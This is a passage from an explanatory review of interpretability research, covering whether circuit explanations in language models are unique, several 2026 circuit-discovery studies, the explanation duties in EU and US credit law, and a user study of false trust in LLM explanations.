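A defender of unicity could require linear maps, or separate groups of neurons. This restriction would make the test meaningful again, but it needs a justification. Sutter and colleagues point to evidence that networks encode some information in non-linear ways, which a linear map would miss. They see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. The restriction also wouldn't guarantee a unique explanation, because both formulas pass in the five-unit network without any map.

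### Combining several criteria

Each test misses something, so it makes sense to use several. *comparing across possible worlds*, a 2026 post in a series called "Which Circuit is it?", tried this on an XOR network with two hidden layers of only two neurons each. The method treats a candidate circuit as one component and everything else in the network as its environment. It then mixes a run on one input with a run on another and asks four questions:

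| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Does the circuit preserve the behaviour when its environment comes from the other run? |
| Necessity | Does the behaviour disappear when the circuit comes from the other run? |
| Completeness | Does the environment fail to restore the behaviour without the circuit? |
| Independence | Does the behaviour survive changes to the environment? |

Several circuits got perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. Completeness and independence were more selective, and the same set of neurons scored highest on both. These two criteria are therefore clearly more useful than circuit error alone for finding out which neurons matter.

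But several circuits used those same neurons with different connections between them, and these circuits all scored the same. This is expected because the tests swap the values of neurons, and the circuits contain the same neurons. The post suggests studying the network's parameters directly next. Ranking candidates will usually produce a winner, even if it explains the network badly, so researchers need to say in advance what score would count as good enough.

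Requiring completeness would also help with the five-unit network. If an explanation had to account for every unit that can change the output, neither XOR formula would be enough alone, since each leaves out some of those units. The account that covers both stages would pass. However, a complete account would be too long to read for a network with millions of hidden neurons, though it is short enough for one with six.

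### Counting equivalent explanations as one

Another reply is that there are many explanations, but they are versions of one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Believers in unicity need a rule for deciding which differences between explanations matter, and this one doesn't depend on anyone's preferences about notation.

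Their method can compare two networks before anyone has interpreted either. It makes variants of each network by altering components that don't affect the behaviour, so that each variant should have the same interpretation as the original. It then checks whether a network's internal values resemble those of its own variant more closely than those of the other network. Each of n rounds includes two such checks, one for each network. If s is the total number of times that a network is closer to its own variant, the score is

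1 − |s/n − 1|

If the networks have the same interpretation, each check is equally likely to go either way, so s/n and the score are both about 1. If each network always resembles its own variant more, s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested this on a task for which they knew the right answers. The networks had to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva built six solutions by hand, four that sorted the list and two that looked for duplicates by counting, and generated 100 variants of each. Pairs of networks with the same solution scored high. Pairs with different sorting solutions scored 0.43 on average, while pairs with one sorting and one counting solution scored 0.01.

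The method therefore detected both the large difference and the smaller ones. But the middling score for the sorting solutions shows that equivalence can be a matter of degree, so someone has to decide how similar two solutions must be to count as equivalent. Six hand-built solutions to one small task are also limited evidence that the scores can be trusted on networks whose mechanisms nobody knows.

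More importantly, the definition doesn't merge the explanations that challenge unicity. Both XOR formulas fit the five-unit network, but it is easy to build a network that implements only one of them. By Sun and Toneva's rule, the formulas are therefore different interpretations, and the five-unit network has both. The scoring method wouldn't reveal this either, because it compares one network with another, and here there is only one.

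## Whether different circuits in language models describe one mechanism

Two researchers who search the same language model for a circuit often find different ones. In small networks, Méloux and colleagues could check every candidate and count how many passed, but nobody can do that for a language model. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use, has 32,491 connections by Mahale's count, and therefore 2^32,491 possible circuits. Researchers instead run a search that returns a single circuit. When two searches return different circuits, the circuits may be separate mechanisms or two descriptions of the same one.

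### How a search finds a circuit

GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. Each of these 156 components adds its output to a running total that all later components can read. A connection in the graph means that one component uses another's output.

To look for a circuit, researchers need a task with a clear right answer. A popular task is completing sentences like "When Ann and Tom went to the bank, Tom gave a coin to", where the model should pick "Ann" and not "Tom". Researchers also need a corrupted version of each prompt, for example with different names, so they can take values from a run that lacks the relevant information.

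ACDC, a widely used method, starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output, testing one connection at a time. It replaces the value the connection carries with the value from the corrupted prompt. If the model's output probabilities change by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the connection. Attribution methods are faster. They use gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each connection, scoring all of them at once, and keep those with the highest scores. Other methods train an on-off switch for every connection, with a penalty for leaving too many on.

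When a search removes connections one at a time, the result can depend on the order. In the earlier network where nodes A and B each copy the input, the search removes whichever node it tests first and must then keep the other.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) changed only the order in which ACDC considered the attention heads within each layer of GPT-2 small. The resulting circuits had 353 connections on average, but only 174 connections appeared in all of them.

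### Seventy-five circuits for copying

In June 2026, Bayat Makou and colleagues published a study of whether a circuit changes when the task stays the same and only the words become rarer or more common. In their copying task, the model reads a series of random words, then sees the first few again and has to predict the next one. After "river lamp stone cloud … river lamp stone", the answer is "cloud".

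They used five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. For each model, they drew words from four frequency bands and from a mixture that served as a control. They ran ACDC three times in each of the five conditions, with new examples each time, which gave 75 circuits (5 models × 5 conditions × 3 runs).

In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average only 37% of their combined connections. Two circuits from the same band shared only 39%, so most of the difference came from running the search again on new examples. The low overlap between bands is therefore little evidence that the model handles rare words with a separate mechanism.

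Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested what the differing connections did. They began with the connections that appeared in all five conditions, added those that appeared in only one band, and measured how much accuracy rose on each band:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other bands / gain on the band the connections came from

In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the connections' own band and by 0.733 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. The same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 0.010. In the smallest model, the transfer efficiency was 81%. So connections that seemed to be for rare words helped almost as much with common ones.

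A core of connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. This result depends heavily on the threshold of three. In the largest model, the connections common to all five conditions kept only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, so the common mechanism must include connections that some of the circuits lack.

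They also swapped internal values between runs on different bands. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the swapped-in value at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence of a single mechanism than it sounds, because the swaps worked best in the later layers, where the model may already have found the answer. Two different ways of computing an answer could store it in the same form.

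Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a positive control to check that their test could detect two mechanisms when two were present. They trained small language models on a task with two rules and put a cue at the start of each prompt to say which rule applied. One rule required the model to copy a token from the prompt, and the other required it to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. They confirmed by direct intervention in six models that copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLP blocks. They then ran the same circuit search and comparisons as before. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their connections and worked almost perfectly on each other's examples. Circuits for different rules shared 21%, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

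The main result also held for a grammar task, in which the Pythia models had to choose between "is" and "are". Transfer efficiency on this task was between 94% and 99%.

The positive control shows that the method can detect two mechanisms in tiny models built to have them, but not that it would detect them in an ordinary language model. ACDC also keeps or drops a connection for every position in the text at once, so it would miss a difference in the positions at which two mechanisms use the same connection. The copying rule is the same for rare and common words, so a single mechanism was likely from the start.

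The paper's title refers to "one mechanism", but Bayat Makou and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion. They accept that their results also fit a model with several independent pathways, each able to do the task. They say researchers would need to disable several circuits in a targeted way to distinguish between these possibilities.

### Nearly 16,000 ways to analyse one task

In August 2026, Mahale reported the opposite kind of experiment, which varied the analysis while keeping the model (GPT-2 small) and the task (picking the right name) fixed. The analyses differed in the quantity the search was meant to preserve, how it removed connections, the source of the corrupted prompts, the measure of success, the threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation.

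The software crashed on one of the seven search objectives, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. For 8,279 of them, no circuit met the required score. The other 7,561 each gave a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a statement of its size and where in the model the behaviour mainly takes place. Mahale designed these statements to resemble what a company might file with a regulator.

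| Layers | Size | Share of settings | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Distributed | 0.4109 | 0.1688 |
| Late | Sparse | 0.2848 | 0.0811 |
| Late | Moderate | 0.0869 | 0.0076 |
| Late | Distributed | 0.0647 | 0.0042 |
| Early | Sparse | 0.0631 | 0.0040 |
| Middle | Moderate | 0.0374 | 0.0014 |
| Middle | Sparse | 0.0356 | 0.0013 |
| Middle | Distributed | 0.0119 | 0.0001 |
| Early | Moderate | 0.0048 | 0.0000 |

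The flip rate is the chance that two randomly chosen settings lead to different statements. If a share p of the settings lead to a given statement, the chance that both chosen settings lead to it is p². These squares add up to about 0.268, so the flip rate is 1 − 0.268, or 73.2%. With nine possible statements, it could be at most about 89%.

Mahale says that the two most common statements contradict each other because one points to early layers and the other to late ones. But the statement about early layers describes large circuits, and the one about late layers describes small ones. A large circuit that starts in the early layers could contain a small circuit made of its last few steps, so both statements could be true of the circuits they describe.

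Circuit size explains much of the disagreement. When Mahale removed size from the statements and compared only circuits with the same number of connections, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. That figure averages over two very different groups. Circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections always led to the same statement. Among smaller circuits of equal size, the flip rate was between 34% and 58%, using statements that still mentioned size. Fixing any one setting helped much less. The flip rate was still 59.4% when the measure of success was fixed, and above 70% when any of the other settings was fixed.

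The searches do better than chance. At fixed size, the flip rate was 27.5% for the circuits they found and 42.3% for random circuits. The advantage came from circuits with 200 connections or fewer. Between 500 and 2,000 connections, random circuits were more consistent, but only because a random circuit that large touches almost every component and so nearly always produces the same statement.

The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their combined connections. This is weaker evidence of different mechanisms than it may seem, because differences in circuit size also limit the overlap. A circuit with 10 connections can share at most 0.1% with one that has 10,000, even if the larger contains all of the smaller. Based on Mahale's counts, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other in about 47% of pairs, so those pairs could not have shared more than 4%, whatever the mechanism.

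Mahale also checked whether the circuits got the same prompts right. Two circuits agreed, in the sense of both being right or both being wrong, on 60% of prompts. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The result was 0.015 and stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable, so they can't be different descriptions of one mechanism.

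However, many of these circuits hardly performed the task. Accuracy rose from 51%, about chance for a choice between two names, to 95% as the circuits grew. A third of the circuits had only 10 connections. Two circuits with chance accuracy will agree only by chance, and neither explains how the model finds the right name.

Such circuits could qualify because the four measures of success differed so much in strictness. Comprehensiveness rejected only 13 of its 3,960 settings, while the others rejected between 63% and 78%, so just over half of the settings that passed used comprehensiveness. It usually measures how far performance falls when one removes the circuit, and a circuit can do well without working on its own.

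The study covers one model and one task. Mahale planned a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper came out.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Word frequency and sample of prompts | Settings of the analysis |
| Main task | Copying a word | Picking the right name |
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
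| Search method | Mostly ACDC | Attribution methods |
| Circuit size | One threshold per model | 10 to 10,000 connections |
| Test of function | Accuracy on other word bands | Agreement on individual prompts, corrected for chance |

Both results could easily be right, since copying may involve one mechanism for all words while picking a name may involve several. The search method probably matters as well. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested an attribution method on models above 160 million parameters, and its circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the original accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC circuits of the same size. Mahale's circuits also came from the attribution family of methods, so some of the low agreement may come from circuits that don't work well.

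The studies' results on function are also more alike than they look, because agreement between circuits is close to chance in both. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples in the larger models, compared with 60% in Mahale's study. But their circuits were right on about 88% to 96% of examples. Two unrelated circuits that are each right 88% of the time would agree on 0.88² + 0.12² = 79% of examples, and at 96% they would agree on 92%.

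Two circuits can have low agreement beyond chance even if they belong to the same mechanism. Suppose a mechanism has three parts, P, Q and R, and usually works with any two of them. If one search finds P and Q and another finds Q and R, the two circuits will fail on different prompts because each lacks a different part. And high accuracy doesn't prove that there is only one mechanism, as the two XOR formulas showed. Researchers would learn more by changing one circuit's values while the rest of the model runs normally, and checking which account predicts the result.

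### How much a small overlap can hide

Chen and colleagues made the most direct attempt to find separate mechanisms in one language model. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. On the task of picking the right name, they found one circuit in GPT-2 small with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289. The two shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of their combined connections. Each circuit got every example right when the researchers set everything outside it to zero. When they repeated the search 20 times, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

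Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains many mechanisms for the task, all active in normal operation. They distinguish these from the backup components that earlier researchers found, which take over only after someone disables the main ones.

Their own results give some reason to doubt that the second circuit is an independent mechanism. After they removed the first circuit, the rest of the model was right only 46% of the time, even though it still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections. An independent mechanism would probably have kept working, unless other connections interfered with it.

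The few shared connections probably account for much of the circuits' accuracy, which a measure of overlap that counts all connections equally can't show. The 11-connection core was right more than 90% of the time by itself, and three of its connections were enough for 87% accuracy. These three form a path from the input through the first MLP block to a late attention head and then to the output. Removing any one of them from the full model made almost no difference, but removing any two cut accuracy to about 31%.

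Chen and colleagues reply that even these three connections are unnecessary. They split the prompts by whether the right answer was the first name or the second, and for each half they found working circuits that used none of the three. But a circuit can succeed on either half by always choosing the name in the same position, without working out who gave what to whom. When the circuits had to handle both halves without the three connections, accuracy was only 52%.

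Another experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that stricter standards make circuits more similar. Using a method that trains switches, they first required circuits only to get the right answer, and the least similar pair shared about 6% of its connections. When they required circuits to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, that figure rose to 34%. They think the extra overlap comes from connections that have little to do with the task. The increase also fits the finding in small networks that adding tasks leaves fewer explanations.

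### Separate groups of neurons that change the same answer

Some researchers study individual neurons instead of whole components. Goodfire, an interpretability company, described a riddle about *The Lion King* that the language model Qwen3-32B answered correctly with "Scar". After the researchers removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons such a change requires and whether a different set could produce it.

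Yavuz used smaller models and questions with two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character in The Lion King. The model has to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a run where the model was asked only the first step. The model then usually gave the answer to the first step. Replacing the values of randomly chosen neurons never had this effect.

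Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Among the questions for which the full group changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

A single mechanism could produce this result, even though it looks like a failure of uniqueness. Suppose each of the 12 neurons weakens the model's preference for "Scar" by 1 point. If the preference starts at 3.5 points, any four neurons are enough to reverse it, so the 12 can be split into three separate groups that each do so. If it starts at 6.5 points, reversing it takes seven neurons, and any two groups of seven must share at least two. The number of separate "alternative explanations" therefore depends on how strong the initial preference was, although the neurons work the same way in both cases.

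The measurements broadly fit this picture. The scaled sum of the neurons' individual effects typically accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets. Separate groups existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the model was less confident and for 4 of the 13 on which it was more confident. This pattern needs confirmation because Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results and the study covered at most 11 questions per model. The tests also covered only the 12 chosen neurons.

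In another experiment, Yavuz shows how easily one can misread what a group of neurons does. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals also made almost no difference. Their values hardly changed from one question to the next, so the neurons affected the model's preference but did not appear to carry information about the particular city.

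### When one circuit combines two mechanisms

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a single circuit can describe two mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing examples of two tasks, addition and recalling which object was in which box, and searching for one circuit.

They measured faithfulness by how strongly a circuit favours the right answer over a wrong one. A circuit scores 1 if it favours the right answer as strongly as the full model does, and 0 if it favours it no more than a model with every connection corrupted. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, were as follows.

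| Examples used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture did at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task. Of its connections, 15% came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the box circuit, and 28% from both. Someone who saw only the high scores would have no reason to suspect that it combined two mechanisms.

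Rai and colleagues also looked for the same problem within single tasks. They made variants of each task, for example by asking about the first object in a list or the eighth, and checked whether a circuit from one variant worked on another. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 had circuits that transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. Those 7 pairs are the best evidence of different mechanisms. Transfer in one direction is harder to interpret because one circuit may include the other, as the larger circuits for rare words seemed to include most of those for common words.

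They recommend grouping examples by which connections seem to matter for each, then searching for a circuit in each group. Their automatic grouping separated the variants in all 7 of the clearest cases, and in 4 of those the resulting circuits divided neatly between the variants. For the other 129 pairs, it did not consistently outperform random splits.

A circuit may also contain parts that the model needs for almost any task. Li and Subramani (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026) tested whether circuits were consistent across examples of one task and specific to that task. They used six tasks and five models, and built circuits from whole components and from single neurons.

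| Using one attribution method | Whole components | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Typical share of one example's circuit that belonged to the task's circuit | 89% | 4% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Li and Subramani found that component circuits were consistent but not specific, while the reverse was true of neuron circuits. In one model, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. The choice of method could also matter more than the task. Two attribution methods gave component circuits for the same task that overlapped by 0.23, while one of the methods gave circuits for different tasks that overlapped by 0.56.

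This makes it harder to infer a shared mechanism from a shared core, because the core could be general-purpose machinery. In the copying study, all 25 attention heads in the largest Pythia model that attended from the point of prediction to the word to be copied were in the core common to all conditions, so at least this part of the core seems to have a role in copying.

### Certified circuits

Researchers can also try to remove the instability from the search itself. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) ran a search about 1,000 times, randomly deleting some of the examples before each run. A connection enters the certified circuit if the search includes it in a large enough share of runs. If the runs disagree too much, the method abstains and leaves the connection out.

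The method comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let p be the chance of deleting each example, and let τ be the share of runs that must agree. With 99.9% confidence, each certified decision stays the same after up to r changes to the set of examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

A change means adding, deleting or replacing one example. Anani and colleagues used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95 for image classifiers. With these values, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change. They reached a radius of 59 with larger sets of examples, which by the formula requires deleting almost 99% of the examples in each run.

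On GPT-2 small, removing unstable connections made the circuit for picking the right name smaller without making it less accurate. The certified circuit used 12.9% of the connections and got every example right, while the circuit from the ordinary search needed 30% to do the same.

The guarantee applies only to a fixed search method with fixed settings, so it doesn't cover most of what Mahale varied. Two analysts with different measures of success could each certify a different circuit. The guarantee also doesn't show that a circuit is unique or even complete. In the network with two copies of the input, a search that always tries to remove B first will return A in every run, so the method would certify A and exclude B.

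Anani and colleagues proved that their circuits are stable, but not that they "provably reflect the concept rather than dataset-specific artifacts", as they claim. Some of their results on images are evidence that the circuits are not faithful to the model. On a set of difficult photographs, the full classifier was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits were right 94% of the time, so the circuits poorly describe what the model does with those photographs. Each circuit was tested only on photographs of its own class, so a crocodile circuit would score well if it was biased towards answering "crocodile".

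One could extend the idea by varying the settings as well as the examples and keeping only what most analyses return. That would deal with more of Mahale's disagreement, but it could remove the parts that the model duplicates. If half the analyses returned node A and half returned node B, neither would have a majority, and the certified circuit would leave out both nodes even though they carry the signal.

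## Whether users and regulators are better served by one explanation or several

Researchers can publish two conflicting circuits without resolving the conflict, but a bank has to give some explanation in its refusal letter. What it should write depends partly on the law and partly on how people use explanations.

### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including most that score people's creditworthiness. Under the current text of Article 86, published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, an applicant refused credit on the basis of such a system's output can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must significantly affect her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where other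 EU law doesn't already give her this right.

The provider, the company that develops the system, has two further duties. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 13* page, it must give the bank instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear", including, where applicable, information that helps the bank interpret the output. It must also keep technical documentation for the authorities. The required contents listed in the AI Act Service Desk's *Annex IV* include the system's "general logic", the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, and the relevance of the different parameters.

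An amendment of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed the provider's duties.

| Provision | Who explains to whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 86 | Deployer (here the bank) to the person affected | 2 August 2026, on the face of the text |
| Article 13 | Provider to deployer | 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
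| Annex IV | Provider to the authorities | The same dates as Article 13 |

Article 86 is in a different chapter from the other two. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the postponement covers only Chapter III. The Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Even so, an applicant may struggle to use Article 86 for now. The rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, and the Act will cover most high-risk systems already in service by then only if their design later changes significantly.

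The United States has required lenders to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a refused applicant can obtain the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, says that the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, but it doesn't require any one method of choosing them. It accepts, for example, choosing the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants.

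These methods can give different answers for the bank's simple formula. Suppose the averages are as follows.

| | Points for savings | Points for credit history | Points for the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 6 | 6 | −10 |
| Average of people who just passed | 12 | 8 | −14 |
| Average of all applicants | 9 | 12 | −10 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant is six points short on savings and two short on credit history, so a bank that gave a single reason would name savings. Compared with all applicants, she is three points short on savings and six short on credit history, so the bank would name credit history. Both reasons are true, and the commentary allows either method.

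None of these rules requires a unique explanation. Annex IV does refer to "the" general logic of a system, but that is no better evidence of unicity than a researcher's reference to "the circuit". The terms "main elements" and "principal reasons" do imply that some factors mattered more than others, so a letter that named only a trivial factor would fall short even if it were true. Lawmakers have therefore assumed that someone can tell which factors mattered most, but they have not specified how.

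### Why auditors want one answer

Mahale proposes a test for whether an explanation is reliable enough to file with a regulator. The test compares the statements produced by all the defensible ways of doing the analysis and finds the most common one. The explanation is "filable" if at least 1 − α of the analyses produce that statement, where α is the tolerance. Mahale considered tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, so at least 80% of the analyses had to agree. In the study of GPT-2 small, where most pairs of analyses led to different statements, 41% produced the most common one. Statements written for an affected person did better but also failed. Even when there were only two possible statements, 73% of the analyses produced the more common one.

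Auditors could still disagree about an explanation that passed this test. If 80% of analyses lead to the same statement, two auditors who choose their analyses independently will both reach it 64% of the time (0.8²). They might also agree on another statement, but that adds at most 4 percentage points (0.2²), so about a third of pairs would disagree. By contrast, two auditors of the bank's simple model could both write down its formula and agree completely. The test also applies only to evidence that a provider chooses to file, and Annex IV doesn't mention circuits.

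Agreement between explanations matters more when the person providing them has a stake in their content. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, discuss two earlier papers on this problem. Bordt and colleagues (2022) considered settings where the developer and the user have opposing aims, and regarded explaining a trained model as an underdetermined task. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) discussed how a provider could exploit this by selecting an explanation that isn't in the user's best interest.

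Lakkaraju and Bastani, whose work Xuan, Small and colleagues describe in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, built explanations that misrepresented a model to hide its unfairness. An auditor with access to the model could expose such an explanation by showing that the model behaves differently. But if a provider selects from several true explanations, the one it chooses may pass every such check. A weaker standard for what counts as a correct explanation gives the provider more explanations to choose from.

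Random variation alone can give a bank several explanations to choose from. Suppose age is among an applicant's top three features in 90% of SHAP runs. A bank that runs the method ten times has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one list that leaves age out, and could publish that one. A regulator can address this by requiring an average over many runs. The choice of baseline is harder to police, because the comparisons with the neighbour and the cousin are both exact.

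An agreed method would remove much of this freedom, if the bank didn't choose it after seeing the results. But the bank could still train twenty equally accurate credit models, apply the method to each, and deploy one whose explanations rarely mention age. Those explanations would be true of the deployed model. But if that model relied on something closely related to age, such as years since the applicant's first job, it might treat older and younger applicants much as a model that used age would. Regulators who want to prevent age discrimination would have to compare the model's decisions across age groups as well as read its explanations.

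### What a single account can hide

A single true explanation can keep an applicant from finding a mistake. Suppose the bank's records wrongly show three years of credit history instead of five. If the bank compares her with her neighbour, it will give her savings as the reason for refusing the loan. The savings figure is correct, so she has no reason to question the decision. If the bank compares her with her cousin, it will give her credit history as the reason, and she may notice the error. Correcting it raises her score from 2 to 6, which is enough for the loan.

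The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants EU guidelines to ensure that explanations are "meaningful, actionable, and linked to enforcement and redress mechanisms". A letter telling the applicant to save another £1,334 is actionable because it helps her apply again, but it doesn't help her seek redress because it assumes the refusal was right. To contest the refusal, she needs to know what the bank believed about her. A list of the data the bank used would reveal the wrong credit history more directly than a second explanation would, so the example supports disclosure in general at least as strongly as it supports multiple explanations.

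Showing more explanations can also make the important one harder to find. A bank could list twenty true reasons and put the decisive one near the end. The commentary on Regulation B sets no maximum number of reasons, but says that more than four are unlikely to help an applicant.

Multiple explanations can also confuse people. Bove and colleagues distinguish contradictions within one explanation, between explanations from the same method, and between explanations from different methods. They call the last kind "incompatible", though such explanations aren't necessarily rivals. They report that disagreement between methods confused participants in several user studies, and that it can lead people to trust a system less or reject it.

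That loss of trust is justified when the explanations contradict each other. If one letter says that the model ignores postcodes and another says that it penalises them, at least one is false, and the applicant is right to be suspicious. But letters that cite different factors, such as her savings and her credit history, may both be true, and she would be wrong to conclude from the difference that the bank had acted arbitrarily. Bove and colleagues note that people sometimes see unstable explanations as proof of unfairness, even though a faithful method will give different explanations for similar people if the model treats them differently.

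### Disclosing the method and the range

A bank could give one main explanation and also disclose how it produced it and how much the result varies. For variation between retrained models, Caraker and colleagues offer a disclosure template and a test of which rankings are stable enough to report. The test trains several models, here M of them, and compares the importance of two features:

Z = average gap in importance / (standard deviation of the gap / √M)

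If Z is below 1.96, the order of the two features counts as unstable. Suppose that, over 25 models, income is more important than debt ratio by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Then Z = 0.02 / (0.10 / 5) = 1, so a bank would report a tie.

With enough models, however, a pair can pass this test even if its order often changes from one model to the next. If the bank trained 100 models and found the same gap and standard deviation, Z would be 2 and the order would count as stable. But if the gaps follow a bell curve, about 42% of the models would still rank debt ratio first. A large Z means that the average order is fairly certain, but an applicant is judged by only one model. She would learn more from the deployed model's ranking and the share of retrained models that reverse it.

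Caraker and colleagues argue that Article 13 requires providers to disclose this instability as a "known and foreseeable circumstance". The provision they cite covers circumstances that may affect a system's accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. It fits their case poorly, because their retrained models can rank features differently while being equally accurate. The duty to help deployers interpret the output is a better basis for their argument, at least when the provider supplies feature rankings for that purpose.

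A disclosed range should cover only one source of variation. The refused applicant's savings have an attribution of −6 relative to the neighbour and 0 relative to the cousin. If the bank reported this as "between −6 and 0", the applicant would probably think the bank was unsure of the effect. Both numbers are exact, so the bank should list them separately and name the comparison beside each. A range is more suitable for results that vary because of random sampling, such as Alice's SHAP values.

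The authorities need more detail than the applicant does. If a provider files its code, settings and random seeds, a second auditor can reproduce the explanation exactly. This doesn't show that the analysis was sound, but the auditor can also change one setting at a time and see when the conclusion changes. A provider could still make its explanation look stable by testing only a narrow set of settings. To prevent this, the regulator could specify which settings to test, or require the provider to register them before running the analysis.

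Two sentences may be enough for an applicant: "Compared with applicants who were just approved, your savings counted most against you. Compared with all applicants, your credit history did." This explanation is short and accurate, and it shows which comparisons were chosen. Diffractive interfaces would let people explore such differences, but they are still untested.

### An experiment with arguments for and against

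Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether people judge a language model's answers more accurately when they see arguments on both sides. They recruited high-school graduates and randomly assigned 25 to each of five conditions. Each person saw eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The model had answered four correctly and four incorrectly, and participants earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgment.

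One group saw only the model's answers. A second also saw its reasoning trace, the text it generated before answering, and a third saw a summary of the trace. A fourth saw an argument that the answer was correct, and a fifth saw arguments for and against it. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were right | False trust |
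|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

People who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers and had the lowest false trust. The one-sided argument made people more willing to accept answers, whether or not they were correct. This fits earlier work by Bansal and colleagues, which Palod and colleagues cite, showing that people tend to agree more with an AI when it gives an explanation.

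The advantage of showing both sides is less clear than Palod and colleagues suggest. Their figures show that false trust fell below the level for answers alone in all four conditions, although they write that this happened only when people saw both sides. They also write that only people who saw both sides accepted more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, but people who saw the summary did too. Overall accuracy was just as high with the full trace.

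The sample was also small. People who saw both sides were right 6.6 percentage points more often than people who saw only the answer. With about 200 judgements in each condition, the 95% margin of error on that difference is roughly 10 points either way if every judgement is treated as independent, and probably wider because each person made eight. The best format also varied with what people knew. Among those who thought they could solve a problem given time, two-sided arguments gave the highest accuracy, at 64.0%. Among those who couldn't solve it, reasoning traces gave slightly higher accuracy than two-sided arguments (58.9% against 56.7%) and less false trust.

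Participants' ratings were a poor guide to what they could learn about the model from an explanation. They rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, more than any other format. Yet a different language model, which had no part in producing the answer, wrote that argument afterwards. The two-sided version came second at 72%, and the trace came last at 57%.

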